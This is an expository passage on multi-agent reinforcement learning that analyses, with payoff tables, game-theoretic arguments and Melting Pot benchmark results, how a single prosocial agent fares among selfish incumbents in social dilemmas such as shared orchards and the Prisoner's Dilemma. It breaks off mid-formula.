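# Exploitation of a Lone Prosocial Agent in Multi-Agent Social Dilemmas

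## One cooperative agent among agents that have not changed

A lone prosocial agent is one that gives weight to the rewards of others, or that its developer has trained or constrained not to harm them, in a population that does not share its objective. Such an agent often does badly in social dilemmas, where each agent has reason to act selfishly, either to gain more or to avoid being the only one that cooperates, although all would do better if all cooperated. This matters in practice because developers can change their own agent but usually cannot control the agents around it.

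Suppose eight agents harvest apples in a shared orchard. Apples regrow faster when more apples hang nearby, and a stripped patch never recovers. Each agent carries a beam that disables any agent it hits for 25 time steps. All eight have learned by trial and error to collect as many apples as they can. A developer then retrains one of them never to strip a patch or fire the beam, and leaves the other seven, the incumbents, unchanged.

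The incumbents can now take the apples that the retrained agent leaves. They can disable it without risking a shot in return, and they have fewer rivals while it is disabled. If it finds a good patch, any of them can drive it off. Its restraint may not save the trees, since a single incumbent can eat the apple it spared.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a twelve-agent version of this orchard. In one experiment, they gave the beam to only one agent. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and collected more apples than they did, while the eleven unarmed agents mostly exhausted the rest of the map. The retrained agent is in the opposite position, as the only unarmed agent.

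### Greed and fear in three small games

The simplest model of the problem has two agents who each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. Four letters name the payoffs. R is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma when:

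- R > P and R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and cooperating alone;
- 2R > T + S, so that the pair cannot do as well by having one defect on the other;
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

In the tables below the row agent's payoff comes first.

Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

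Greed and fear both make cooperation risky here. Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator (greed) and 1 instead of 0 against a defector (fear).

Chicken:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, greed is the only motive to defect. Mutual defection is the worst outcome, so an agent whose opponent is certain to defect does better to cooperate and receive a payoff of 1.

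Stag Hunt:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag (cooperate) | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Hunt hare (defect) | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the Stag Hunt from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), an agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing, while one that hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other agent does. No agent wants to leave a successful stag hunt, so the only danger is that agents hunt hare for fear of being left alone. The 2017 paper has a Stag Hunt in which the hare hunter gets 3 if its partner hunts stag alone and 1 if both hunt hare, so it does gain when its partner cooperates alone. Whether anyone profits from a lone cooperator therefore depends on the payoffs used in a particular Stag Hunt.

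### From single moves to learned behaviour

In a game played over many steps, an agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into what it does, and cooperation is a feature of the whole policy rather than a single choice. The 2017 definition of a sequential social dilemma extends the payoff test to such games. Leibo and colleagues applied it to Gathering, a two-agent game in which agents collect apples and can temporarily disable each other with a beam. Agents trained where apples were plentiful or time-outs short seldom fired, while those trained where apples were scarce and time-outs long became aggressive. The researchers then paired the two kinds of agents in each combination and used the average returns as R, S, T and P. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four values pass the test.

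Most of the Gathering settings that passed were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to take turns disabling one another, so each gets some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fires gets no such time, which is directly relevant to the retrained agent. The labels need a cut-off because agents can be more or less aggressive, and a policy in the middle may count as neither cooperation nor defection.

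For larger groups, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the four cells with two curves. In slightly simplified notation, C(k) is the return of an agent that cooperates while k of the others cooperate, and D(k) is the return of one that defects. With N agents, the game is a dilemma if C(N−1) exceeds both D(0) and C(0), and if D(k) exceeds C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to teams of language-model agents.

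If all the incumbents defect, a lone cooperator sits at the far left of these curves. It earns C(0) where a defector would have earned D(0), and each incumbent earns D(1) where it would have earned D(0). Exploitation then requires two things:

C(0) < D(0) and D(1) > D(0).

The Prisoner's Dilemma above meets both conditions (0 < 1 and 4 > 1). In the Stag Hunt, the cooperator gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by defecting, but the other agent gets 2 either way, so this is failed coordination. In Chicken, the other agent gains a great deal, but the cooperator also gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by defecting.

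When Perolat and colleagues compared policies that fire the beam with policies that do not, those that fired earned more at every mix of the two. Early in training, having one more agent that didn't fire lowered the returns of both groups. Late in training, it raised the returns of the agents that still fired, but the researchers report this only for mixes in which more than five agents already didn't fire. A likely explanation is that disabled agents don't eat, so shooting reduces harvesting from the trees. An agent that is alone in giving up its beam could therefore earn less than the others without raising their returns.

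Whether one cooperative agent can sustain a shared resource also depends on the type of dilemma. Guo and colleagues put five different language models together in two games. In one, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and a single cooperative agent kept them growing but reduced its own return by doing so. In the other, set in an orchard, a single cooperator could not stop the group from using up the apples.

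### Three meanings of "prosocial"

One way to make an agent prosocial is to change what it values. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use the objective

U_i = (1 − a)R_i + aR_j,

where R_i is the agent's own reward, R_j is its partner's, and a sets how much the partner counts. At a = 0 the agent is selfish, at a = 0.5 it weighs both equally, and at a = 1 it ignores itself. They mostly keep a at or below 0.5, because the agent will then give up reward of its own only if the total rises.

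Against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating is worth 4a to this agent and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates whenever a exceeds one quarter. The threshold is the same against a cooperator. Above it, the agent cooperates whatever its partner does, so a defector can exploit it. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag beside a partner committed to hare is worth 2a and hunting hare is worth 2, so any agent that is not completely selfless hunts hare. It hunts stag alone only if it wrongly expects its partner to join, perhaps because its training partners always did. However, a partner that is still learning may follow it to the stag, as Peysakhovich and Lerer found.

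Another method trains the agent on the group's average reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, show how this relates to weighting. If an agent keeps a share s of its own reward and receives an equal part of what each of the other n − 1 agents gives up, its objective is

sR_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

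At s = 1/n this is the group average. In the eight-agent orchard, s would be one eighth, and an apple would count the same whoever ate it. But the agents in that paper agree to exchange rewards, and a lone retrained agent has no such agreement. Its training signal changes, but the incumbents give it none of their rewards. The signal is also harder to learn from. If all eight agents harvest equally, seven eighths of it reflects apples that others picked, and an agent can learn to do very little while the others keep its score up. Researchers call this the "lazy agent" problem.

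The developer can also forbid harmful actions without changing the agent's objective. Hughes and colleagues created cooperators this way in Harvest, an orchard game, by preventing some agents from gathering apples in sparse areas. Such an agent still has the objective of collecting apples for itself, and will presumably do so in any way the rule allows. The rule also constrains the agent no matter how the incumbents behave. This approach suits an orchard, where cooperation means holding back, much better than a polluted river, where cooperation means cleaning, because a prohibition can't make agents clean.

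### Four ways to say that it loses reward

Whichever method the developer uses, a report that the agent "loses reward" leaves open what it lost relative to. Suppose the retrained agent now collects 40 apples per episode. These invented figures give four possible comparisons:

| Compared with | Apples | The agent's 40 looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Its own return before retraining | 30 | a gain of 10 |
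| A baseline agent in its position now | 45 | a loss of 5 |
| The average incumbent beside it | 38 | a lead of 2 |
| Its self-play return | 60 | a loss of 20 |

A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed. Here the old figure might date from a season with fewer apples. Even in an identical orchard, incumbents that keep learning may treat the agent differently from month to month. Freezing the incumbents' policies removes the second problem.

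The baseline agent is trained only on its own reward and put in the same position, with the same incumbents and the same trees. Comparison with it gives the best estimate of how much reward an agent gives up by being prosocial. The incumbents' own returns are a poorer guide, because an agent can earn less than they do and still have chosen well. In Chicken, a cooperator facing a defector gets 1 while the defector gets 4, but the cooperator would have earned 0 by defecting. The self-play return is what the agent earns among the agents it trained with. If those agents were equally restrained, its return can be expected to fall somewhat when it joins less restrained ones, and the fall alone does not show that any of them took advantage of it.

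The four rows are not enough to determine whether exploitation has occurred. We also need the incumbents' average beside the baseline agent. If that average is 35, the prosocial agent's restraint has left it with 5 fewer apples and each incumbent with 3 more. This is exploitation by the definition above, even though the agent earns more than it used to and more than the incumbents that gain from its restraint. The orchard as a whole yields 306 apples instead of 290, so a developer might reasonably accept the agent's loss. If the incumbents had averaged 38 beside either agent, they would have gained nothing from the prosocial agent's restraint, and its 5-apple loss would need another explanation.

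### Telling the causes of a low score apart

The agent can score below the baseline for three main reasons: incumbents exploit its restraint, its choices don't fit theirs, or it learned its task badly. The agent's average return alone is not enough to tell these apart.

| Cause | Incumbents' return, compared with their return beside the baseline agent | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Higher, because of the restraint | The agent performs well when tested alone |
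| Failed coordination | The same or lower | The agent's return recovers with partners that make the matching choice |
| Poor training | Higher, lower or the same | The agent also performs badly when tested alone |

The incumbents' return is the easiest figure to leave out. The main score in the Melting Pot suite averages only the returns of the agents under test, although Leibo and colleagues propose the mean return of the background agents as a secondary measure. That measure can also be misleading, because an agent that harvests badly leaves apples on the trees, which benefits its neighbours just as deliberate restraint would.

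Self-play is a doubtful test of skill in an orchard, for a related reason. A group of incompetent agents can look cooperative. In experiments by Perolat and colleagues, agents that still moved at random produced a group total close to the highest the population reached, because they harvested too poorly to strip the trees. As they learned to harvest, the total fell by more than half. Testing the agent alone in a small orchard avoids this problem because its return then depends only on how well it harvests and conserves.

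If the change is a prohibition, the developer can test it more cleanly by imposing the rule on the baseline agent, without further training, and running that agent among the same frozen incumbents. The agent's learned skills are then the same with and without the rule, so any difference in its return or the incumbents' returns comes from the rule.

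## What game theory predicts for a single cooperator

If the incumbents are frozen, part of the result is predictable without any test. Their policies stay the same however the developer changes the one agent, so for that agent they are part of the environment, like the trees. Its return then depends only on its own policy. Let J(π) be the return it gets from policy π among these incumbents. A policy π* is a best response if

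J(π*) ≥ J(π) for every policy π the agent could follow.

If a selfish agent has already converged to a best response and the other agents are frozen, retraining it to be prosocial cannot raise its own reward. The same is true of retraining it for any other goal. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018), a survey of research on which preferences survive competition, calls a situation a decision problem when each agent's payoff depends only on its own choice. Freezing the other agents turns a social dilemma into a decision problem for the one agent that can still change.

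Training rarely finds an exact best response, so a small gain would not be surprising. If the selfish agent was 2 apples short of the best possible return, retraining could add up to 2 apples. Ties are also possible, because a frozen policy can still react to what other agents do. If the incumbents cooperate only with agents that cooperate, a selfish agent that has converged may already be cooperating, and making it prosocial may change nothing.

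It does not follow that the incumbents gain when the agent loses. We can say more if the agent maximises (1 − a)R_i + aR_o, where R_o is the incumbents' total reward, and if it finds the best policy for that objective among these same incumbents. Its old policy was still available to it, so the new one must score at least as well:

(1 − a) × (change in its own reward) + a × (change in the incumbents' total) ≥ 0.

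The incumbents' total must therefore rise by at least (1 − a)/a times the agent's loss. At a = 0.5 they gain at least as much as the agent loses, and at a = 0.2 at least four times as much. If such an agent loses reward and the incumbents' total does not rise, it has not optimised its objective among them, and failed coordination or poor training is the more likely explanation. This minimum gain is not guaranteed if the agent is under a ban or learned its policy among different partners.

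### One contributor among eight

In a public-goods game, each of eight agents can put one unit into a common pot. The pot triples, and all eight share it equally. Each unit contributed therefore returns 3/8 of a unit to every agent, including the contributor.

| Number of contributors | Each contributor nets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
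| 3 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 8 | 2 | – |

The lone contributor loses 0.625 while each of the other seven gains 0.375, so this is exploitation in the full sense. The group as a whole gains 2. With three or more contributors, each does better than if nobody had contributed, but any of them could still gain 0.625 by stopping.

Whether a prosocial agent contributes here depends on whether its weight on others, a, multiplies the incumbents' total reward or their average reward. With the total, the agent contributes when 2.625a exceeds 0.625(1 − a), or when a is above about 0.19. With the average, a must exceed 0.625. Two developers could therefore both report a weight of 0.5 even though only the agent that uses the total would contribute.

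Exploitation can be harder to detect in a larger group. With 80 agents and contributions still tripled, the lone contributor loses about 0.96 and each incumbent gains less than 0.04. The incumbents' combined gain is slightly larger than before, but a researcher could easily miss any one incumbent's gain in a noisy simulation.

The contributor also earns 1 less than each of its neighbours, although it gave up only 0.625 compared with a baseline agent. The other 0.375 is what its contribution gave each neighbour. In a very large population of agents that meet in pairs, this second part of the gap almost disappears, because one newcomer hardly affects what the average resident earns. Much of evolutionary game theory assumes such a population, so its comparisons between newcomers and residents need some care when applied to eight agents in an orchard.

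### Rare cooperators in repeated games

Evolutionary game theorists model a population in which strategies that earn more become more common. A resident strategy is evolutionarily stable if its players earn strictly more than newcomers playing any other strategy, as long as the newcomers are rare enough. An evolutionarily stable strategy must be a best response to itself.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) applied this kind of analysis to a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same two agents play repeatedly. In an example with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, each round leads to another with probability 0.9, so a meeting lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average. The incumbents always defect. One newcomer always cooperates, and another plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move.

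| Newcomer's strategy against a permanent defector | Newcomer's expected total | Defector's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect (the baseline) | 10 | 10 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 50 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | 14 |

The tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and then 1 in each of the nine further rounds it can expect. The defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others. Both newcomers do worse than a defector would, but the tit-for-tat player falls short by only 1 point, compared with 10 for the unconditional cooperator, because the exploitation stops after one round. Among incumbents that play tit for tat, an unconditional cooperator earns 30, the same as they do, while a permanent defector earns only 14.

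Tit for tat can do better among defectors if several players arrive together and meet each other more often than chance would dictate. Suppose a share p of each newcomer's meetings are with its own kind. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, so a member of the cluster beats the residents' 10 if

30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, or p > 1/21.

It needs fewer than 5% of its meetings to be inside the cluster. Unconditional cooperators also earn 30 with each other but nothing from defectors, so they need more than a third of their meetings to be inside the cluster (30p > 10, where p is that share).

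Both thresholds assume that the cluster is a tiny part of the population, so the defectors meet each other almost all the time and their average stays at 10. If newcomers make up a tenth of the population, the defectors meet them more often and score higher. The threshold then rises to about 0.42 for unconditional cooperators and about 0.07 for tit for tat. Random mixing alone would put tit for tat above its threshold, because these players would have a tenth of their meetings with each other. Without clustering, unconditional cooperators never score as well as the defectors, however many cooperators there are.

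A lone agent has p = 0, so it cannot reach either threshold. Changing several agents at once would help only if they met each other often enough. Tit for tat also relies on pairwise meetings, where an agent can stop cooperating with one particular partner. In the eight-agent public-goods game, an agent that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts all the other agents.

### When others respond to a known preference

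The defectors in these examples would behave the same way whatever they knew about the newcomer. A fixed disposition can be an advantage when others know about it and adjust to it. The economist Thomas Schelling calls this commitment in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. An agent may be able to constrain an opponent by first restricting its own choices, but the opponent must know about the restriction and believe that it will last.

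Commitment can also favour aggression. Alger and Weibull illustrate this in their survey with a hawk-dove game, which has the same structure as Chicken:

| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| Dove | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Two selfish agents in the symmetric equilibrium each play hawk with probability 2/3 and earn 2/3 on average. If one agent is known to play hawk every time, a selfish partner's best reply is dove, and the committed agent gets 4. This advantage shrinks as committed hawks become more common and meet each other more often. When 10 in every 13 agents are committed hawks, they and the selfish agents both average about 0.15.

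Economists who study the evolution of preferences have worked out when altruism can have a similar advantage. In their models, each agent chooses the action it most prefers, and its preferences may include concern for others, but its success depends only on its material payoff. The results depend mainly on whether agents can see each other's preferences and whether similar agents tend to meet.

When preferences are hidden and agents meet at random in a large population, self-interest does well. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, find that self-interest is locally stable in essentially any standard setting, provided the population is divided into many subgroups. For two-player games with finitely many actions, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) show that, with hidden preferences and random matching, behaviour can be stable only if it is an equilibrium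 of the underlying material game. This is close to the case of frozen incumbents, because the residents cannot tell a rare altruist from anyone else and so do not adjust to it. The altruist has to do its best against their existing behaviour.

Visible preferences change the outcome, partly because agents of the same kind can recognise each other. In one of the survey's examples, selfish agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma and are joined by mutants who cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. The mutants earn as much as the selfish agents when the two types meet and more when they meet each other, so the selfish population is unstable. Dekel and colleagues find that, with visible preferences, only behaviour that gives the highest payoff when everyone adopts it can be stable. But a single mutant has no others to recognise, so it would defect against every selfish agent and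 earn exactly what they do.

A lone altruist can gain from being visible only if the selfish agents themselves change their behaviour towards it. Bester and Güth (1998) analysed a game in which this can happen. Two agents choose effort levels x and y, and the agent choosing x receives

(b − x)x + cxy.

If c is positive, more effort by one agent makes effort more worthwhile for the other, and economists call the efforts strategic complements. If c is negative, more effort by one makes effort less worthwhile for the other, and they are called strategic substitutes.

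In this example, b = 10 and one altruist maximises its own payoff plus a quarter of its partner's (a = 0.2 in the weighting above). Its selfish partner either keeps the effort level it chose when paired with another selfish agent or, knowing the altruist's preference, chooses its best reply. The altruist's payoff is listed first.

| | Both selfish | Altruist with frozen partner | Altruist with responsive partner |
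|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (c = 0.5) | 44.44, 44.44 | 44.27, 45.83 | 44.64, 45.96 |
| Substitutes (c = −0.5) | 16.00, 16.00 | 15.94, 16.50 | 15.80, 16.55 |

The altruist loses in both games when its partner's strategy is fixed, as the best-response argument implies. When the partner can respond and efforts are complements, the altruist works harder, its partner follows, and both end up better off than two selfish agents, although the altruist still earns less than its partner. When the partner can respond and efforts are substitutes, the altruist holds back to spare its partner, and the partner takes advantage by doing more. The altruist then loses about three times as much as it does when the partner's strategy is fixed.

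Possajennikov (2000) extended the analysis to negative weights and found that the evolutionarily stable weight on the partner's payoff in this game is c/2. The stable preference is therefore mildly altruistic with complements and spiteful with substitutes. Spite is stable in the latter case because an agent known to dislike its partner's success can induce the partner to give way.

Harvesting from a shared orchard is probably closer to the case of substitutes, at least in the short run, because one agent can take the apples another leaves. Cleaning a river may be too, if the river needs no more work once it is clean enough. An incumbent that adapts to a restrained agent might then leave that agent worse off than an incumbent with a frozen policy would. A Stag Hunt is more favourable to the restrained agent, and Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem on that game depends on a partner that learns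 to respond.

An incumbent that meets the same agent many times can learn from its behaviour and respond to its objective without seeing it directly, and the outcome may approach that of models in which preferences are visible. In a large group, though, an incumbent that cannot tell the changed agent from the rest will adjust to average behaviour, which one agent barely alters.

### When similar agents meet

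Cooperation can also do well when preferences are hidden, if similar agents meet more often than they would by chance. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) measures this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ. The index is the probability that a resident meets a resident minus the probability that a newcomer meets a resident, in the limit where newcomers are very rare. For such newcomers, σ equals p, the share of their meetings that are within their own cluster. It is 0 under random matching and 1/2 for interactions between siblings.

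The preference that they find to be stable differs from ordinary altruism. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y, an agent with degree of morality κ maximises

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The second term is what the agent would earn if its partner acted as it does. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everybody did it. Under some technical conditions, evolution in this model favours κ = σ, because rare newcomers to a population with that degree of morality cannot do better by behaving differently.

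In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, agents with this stable preference always defect if σ is at most 1/4, always cooperate if it is at least 2/3, and cooperate some of the time in between. A cluster of unconditional cooperators can enter a population of defectors once σ exceeds 1/3, but a fully cooperative population is secure only if σ is at least 2/3. Below 2/3, newcomers that defect occasionally can do better than the cooperators around them.

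For a developer with one prosocial agent, σ is effectively 0, where the stable preference is self-interest. But evolutionary stability is a demanding standard that the developer may not need to meet. It concerns which types would spread if agents imitated the most successful types, whereas a deployed agent can keep earning less than the incumbents for as long as its developer accepts that.

### Giving up the power to retaliate

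A ban on harmful actions commits an agent too, and other agents may respond in ways its developer did not intend. Suppose the developer forbids one agent to play hawk in the hawk-dove game above. If the incumbent's policy is fixed and it still plays hawk two thirds of the time, its average payoff rises from 2/3 to 10/3, while the restricted agent still earns 2/3. This does not yet count as exploitation, because the restricted agent has lost nothing. Once the incumbent learns that its opponent never plays hawk, its best reply is to play hawk every time, which raises its payoff to 4 and lowers the restricted agent's to 0.

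That game does not separate two effects of a ban. An agent that cannot harm others will never attack first, which may reassure them. It will also never retaliate, which removes a reason to leave it alone. Schelling observes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the willingness to hurt an adversary depends on how much the adversary can hurt in return.

The orchard gives a simple way to weigh the two effects. An incumbent is deciding whether to fire its beam at another agent. Let g be the number of apples it gains by firing, after subtracting the time this takes, and let L be the number it loses if the other agent hits it. If the incumbent holds its fire, the other agent attacks with probability q. If it fires, the other agent retaliates with probability r. Firing is worth g − rL on average and holding fire is worth −qL, so the incumbent fires if

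g > (r − q)L.

If the incumbent knows about the ban and believes it, q and r are both zero, and the incumbent fires if g > 0. The following invented cases both use L = 5.

| | g | q | r | (r − q)L | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable attack, strong deterrent | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | Holds fire | Fires |
| Unprofitable attack, strong fear | −1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −2.5 | Fires | Holds fire |

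In the first case, the incumbent always stood to gain from firing, and only the threat of retaliation stopped it. The ban removes that threat, so the incumbent has a reason to attack. In the second, firing wastes time the incumbent could have spent harvesting, but it fires anyway because it expects the other agent to shoot first. With the ban in place, it no longer expects this and can harvest instead, so both agents benefit.

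This suggests that before imposing a ban on attacking, a developer should determine whether the incumbents would profit from attacking an agent that was certain never to attack them. They probably would where apples are scarce and time-outs are long, as in the settings that made Leibo and colleagues' agents aggressive.

A narrower rule could forbid the agent to fire first but allow it to fire back. This sets q to zero and leaves r unchanged, so the incumbent fires only if g > rL. In both cases in the table, the incumbent would not fire. But the agent can still do harm, and it may retaliate against something that was not an attack.

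The incumbents may also discover the two effects of a full ban at different speeds. An incumbent that has not been firing needs only a few shots to learn that the restricted agent does not fire back. An incumbent that fires at every opportunity gets little evidence of how the restricted agent behaves when left alone, so it may keep shooting at an agent that is no longer a threat.

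## Tests against fixed background populations

Melting Pot, a suite of simulated games released by Leibo and colleagues in 2021, places agents among unfamiliar agents whose policies are fixed. The researchers tested selfish and prosocial versions of the same agents and reported each version's score in every test. These scores are the clearest evidence of how a prosocial agent fares in the minority.

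### How a test works

The suite separates the physical world from the agents in it. A substrate is the map, the objects on it and the rules. A background population is a set of agents that the designers trained in advance. A substrate and a background population together form a scenario. The agents under test, called focal agents, may practise on the substrate without limit, but they first meet the background population in the test. No agent learns during the test.

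Leibo and colleagues motivate this design with the example of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Focal agents are the minority in visitor mode and the majority in resident mode, and a few scenarios split the places evenly between focal and background agents. A universalization test fills every place with copies of one focal agent to find out what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

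Melting Pot's designers gave many background agents artificial rewards to produce particular behaviour. In one orchard game, for example, they penalised agents for crossing an invisible line down the middle of a room, which made them keep to their own half. They then ran 10 to 30 episodes to check that the agents behaved as intended. Melting Pot's "defectors" were therefore usually built to defect, rather than having learned to do so because defecting earned more under the game's own rewards.

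The researchers trained the focal agents with two general-purpose learning algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, and one specific to multi-agent games, OPRE. With each algorithm, they trained a group of agents together for a billion steps. Selfish agents learned from their own rewards, and prosocial agents learned from the group's average reward. The researchers then drew focal agents at random from the trained group and recorded their mean return.

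They also trained selfish A3C agents, called exploiters, in the test scenario itself, with its background population. An exploiter thus tries to learn a best response to that population, and its score gives a rough idea of how much a visitor could earn.

### What the visitors earned

Several of the games turn payoff tables from game theory into a world with eight agents. The agents collect tokens that stand for the two choices and fire a beam at one another to play a round. An agent that holds three stag tokens and one hare token plays stag with a weight of three quarters. In the two Territory games, nine agents claim resources by colouring them, and each resource gives reward to its current owner. The Commons Harvest games have sixteen agents in an orchard. In the Closed version, the apples grow in rooms that one agent can defend, while in the Partnership version each room has two entrances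 and needs two defenders.

Each cell below gives the selfish agents' average return, followed by the prosocial agents' average return.

| Game and background agents | Focal agents | A3C | V-MPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, seven hare hunters | 1 | 28.6 / 6.6 | 20.8 / 3.7 | 26.4 / 2.4 |
| Chicken, seven agents that seek out doves | 1 | 14.1 / 7.7 | 13.9 / 7.6 | 13.2 / 7.0 |
| Territory: Open, eight busy claimers | 1 | 60.4 / 7.1 | 94.2 / 39.0 | 58.2 / 19.3 |
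| Territory: Rooms, eight aggressors | 1 | 27.3 / 12.9 | 5.7 / 4.3 | 6.2 / 15.3 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed, twelve agents that fire often | 4 | 44.0 / 1.5 | 81.2 / 4.7 | 34.4 / 4.7 |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership, twelve agents that fire often | 4 | 71.6 / 21.8 | 102.4 / 52.6 | 71.5 / 45.9 |

The prosocial agents earned less in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The researchers trained each algorithm only once on each game, so luck could explain any single result, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In the Commons Harvest games, the visitors came in groups of four, so the prosocial agents weren't strictly alone.

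### What self-play reveals about the cause

An agent's low score with unfamiliar co-players could come from exploitation, failed coordination or poor training. Self-play returns help identify the poorly trained agents.

| Game | A3C | V-MPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 29.8 / 26.0 | 26.8 / 25.4 | 29.5 / 41.6 |
| Chicken | 15.6 / 23.8 | 12.5 / 22.3 | 14.8 / 24.7 |
| Territory: Open | 77.3 / 19.7 | 62.6 / 23.0 | 60.6 / 58.5 |
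| Territory: Rooms | 236.3 / 199.4 | 54.4 / 233.3 | 220.3 / 112.2 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 50.6 / 16.8 | 99.4 / 26.1 | 52.9 / 27.6 |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership | 19.5 / 20.1 | 21.1 / 45.3 | 19.0 / 39.5 |

In Territory: Open, prosocial and selfish OPRE agents did about equally well in self-play, scoring 58.5 and 60.6. As visitors, the prosocial agents scored 19.3 and the selfish ones 58.2. Because this gap appears only when the agents play with unfamiliar agents, poor training is unlikely to explain it.

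The rules of the game may explain the poor result. A newly claimed resource gives no reward for 100 steps and then gives the same reward whoever owns it. Taking a resource from a neighbour therefore loses the group 100 steps of reward and gains it nothing, so training an agent on the group's average reward should teach it to leave its neighbours' resources alone. The background agents in this scenario claim as much as they can, often over existing claims, and could keep anything they took from such an agent. Prosocial agents also did badly as the majority. Eight prosocial OPRE agents averaged 21.1 alongside one background agent, while eight selfish OPRE agents averaged 44.3 in the same setting.

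The results for the other two algorithms are less informative about this game. Prosocial A3C agents did poorly in self-play, and as visitors they earned 7.1, slightly less than an agent that moved at random. Prosocial V-MPO agents also did poorly in self-play but earned more as visitors, as did selfish V-MPO agents.

In Commons Harvest: Closed, the prosocial agents also earned less in self-play, only about a quarter to a half of the selfish agents' returns under all three algorithms, so their low scores as visitors are weaker evidence of exploitation than the size of the gap suggests. Still, as visitors they kept only 9% to 18% of their self-play return, while the selfish agents kept 65% to 87%. Success in this game depends on keeping others out of a room, and an agent that values everyone's apples equally has little reason to learn to do that, except to protect the trees from overharvesting.

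In Commons Harvest: Partnership, the prosocial OPRE agents were clearly competent, earning 39.5 in self-play, about twice the selfish agents' 19.0. They earned more, 45.9, as visitors to a hostile population, but this was 25.6 points below the selfish baseline of 71.5. The designers expected four visitors to have little chance of finding one another and defending a room here, and thought the best course was to harvest quickly and, after an invasion, more or less unsustainably.

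Greedy neighbours don't seem to explain the whole shortfall. In another scenario from the same suite, the twelve background agents are good partners who guard an entrance and harvest sustainably, yet prosocial OPRE visitors earned only 3.6, compared with 17.5 for selfish ones. Well-guarded rooms probably keep latecomers out whatever their intentions, and the prosocial agents may have been bad at getting into a room.

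Territory: Rooms gives a mixed result because almost no agent coped with the aggressors. The exploiter earned 273.4, while no other agent averaged more than 27.3. The prosocial V-MPO agents fell from 233.3 in self-play to 4.3, but the selfish V-MPO agents earned only 5.7, so the fall is not clear evidence that prosociality made agents easier to exploit.

The best evidence that others exploit a lone prosocial agent comes from Chicken. The background agents in that scenario had trained alongside hawks and doves, and had learned to look for partners who were collecting dove tokens and play hawk against them. Prosocial agents scored higher than selfish agents in self-play under all three algorithms, so they had learned to play the game. But when placed alone among the background agents, they earned little more than half as much as selfish agents did, again under all three.

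### Poor results among cooperators

Defectors can't explain everything, because lone prosocial visitors also did badly in populations that cooperated.

| One visitor among | A3C | V-MPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven stag hunters | 34.2 / 20.9 | 29.8 / 18.1 | 34.1 / 16.4 |
| Seven cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 30.9 / 5.7 | 21.3 / 6.0 | 28.2 / 5.5 |
| Seven who cooperate until twice defected on | 52.3 / 8.7 | 33.3 / 10.1 | 46.8 / 7.5 |

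Selfish agents predictably do well among unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since they can exploit them. Surprisingly, prosocial A3C agents earned only 5.7 among seven unfamiliar agents that the designers had trained to cooperate, compared with 20.0 in self-play, where every agent was prosocial.

Part of the reason may be a rule about who stays in the game. After each round, the agent with the smaller payoff drops out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. Suppose one agent's tokens are cooperative in proportion x and its partner's in proportion y. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here (3, 0, 4 and 1), the agent receives

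1 + 3y − x,

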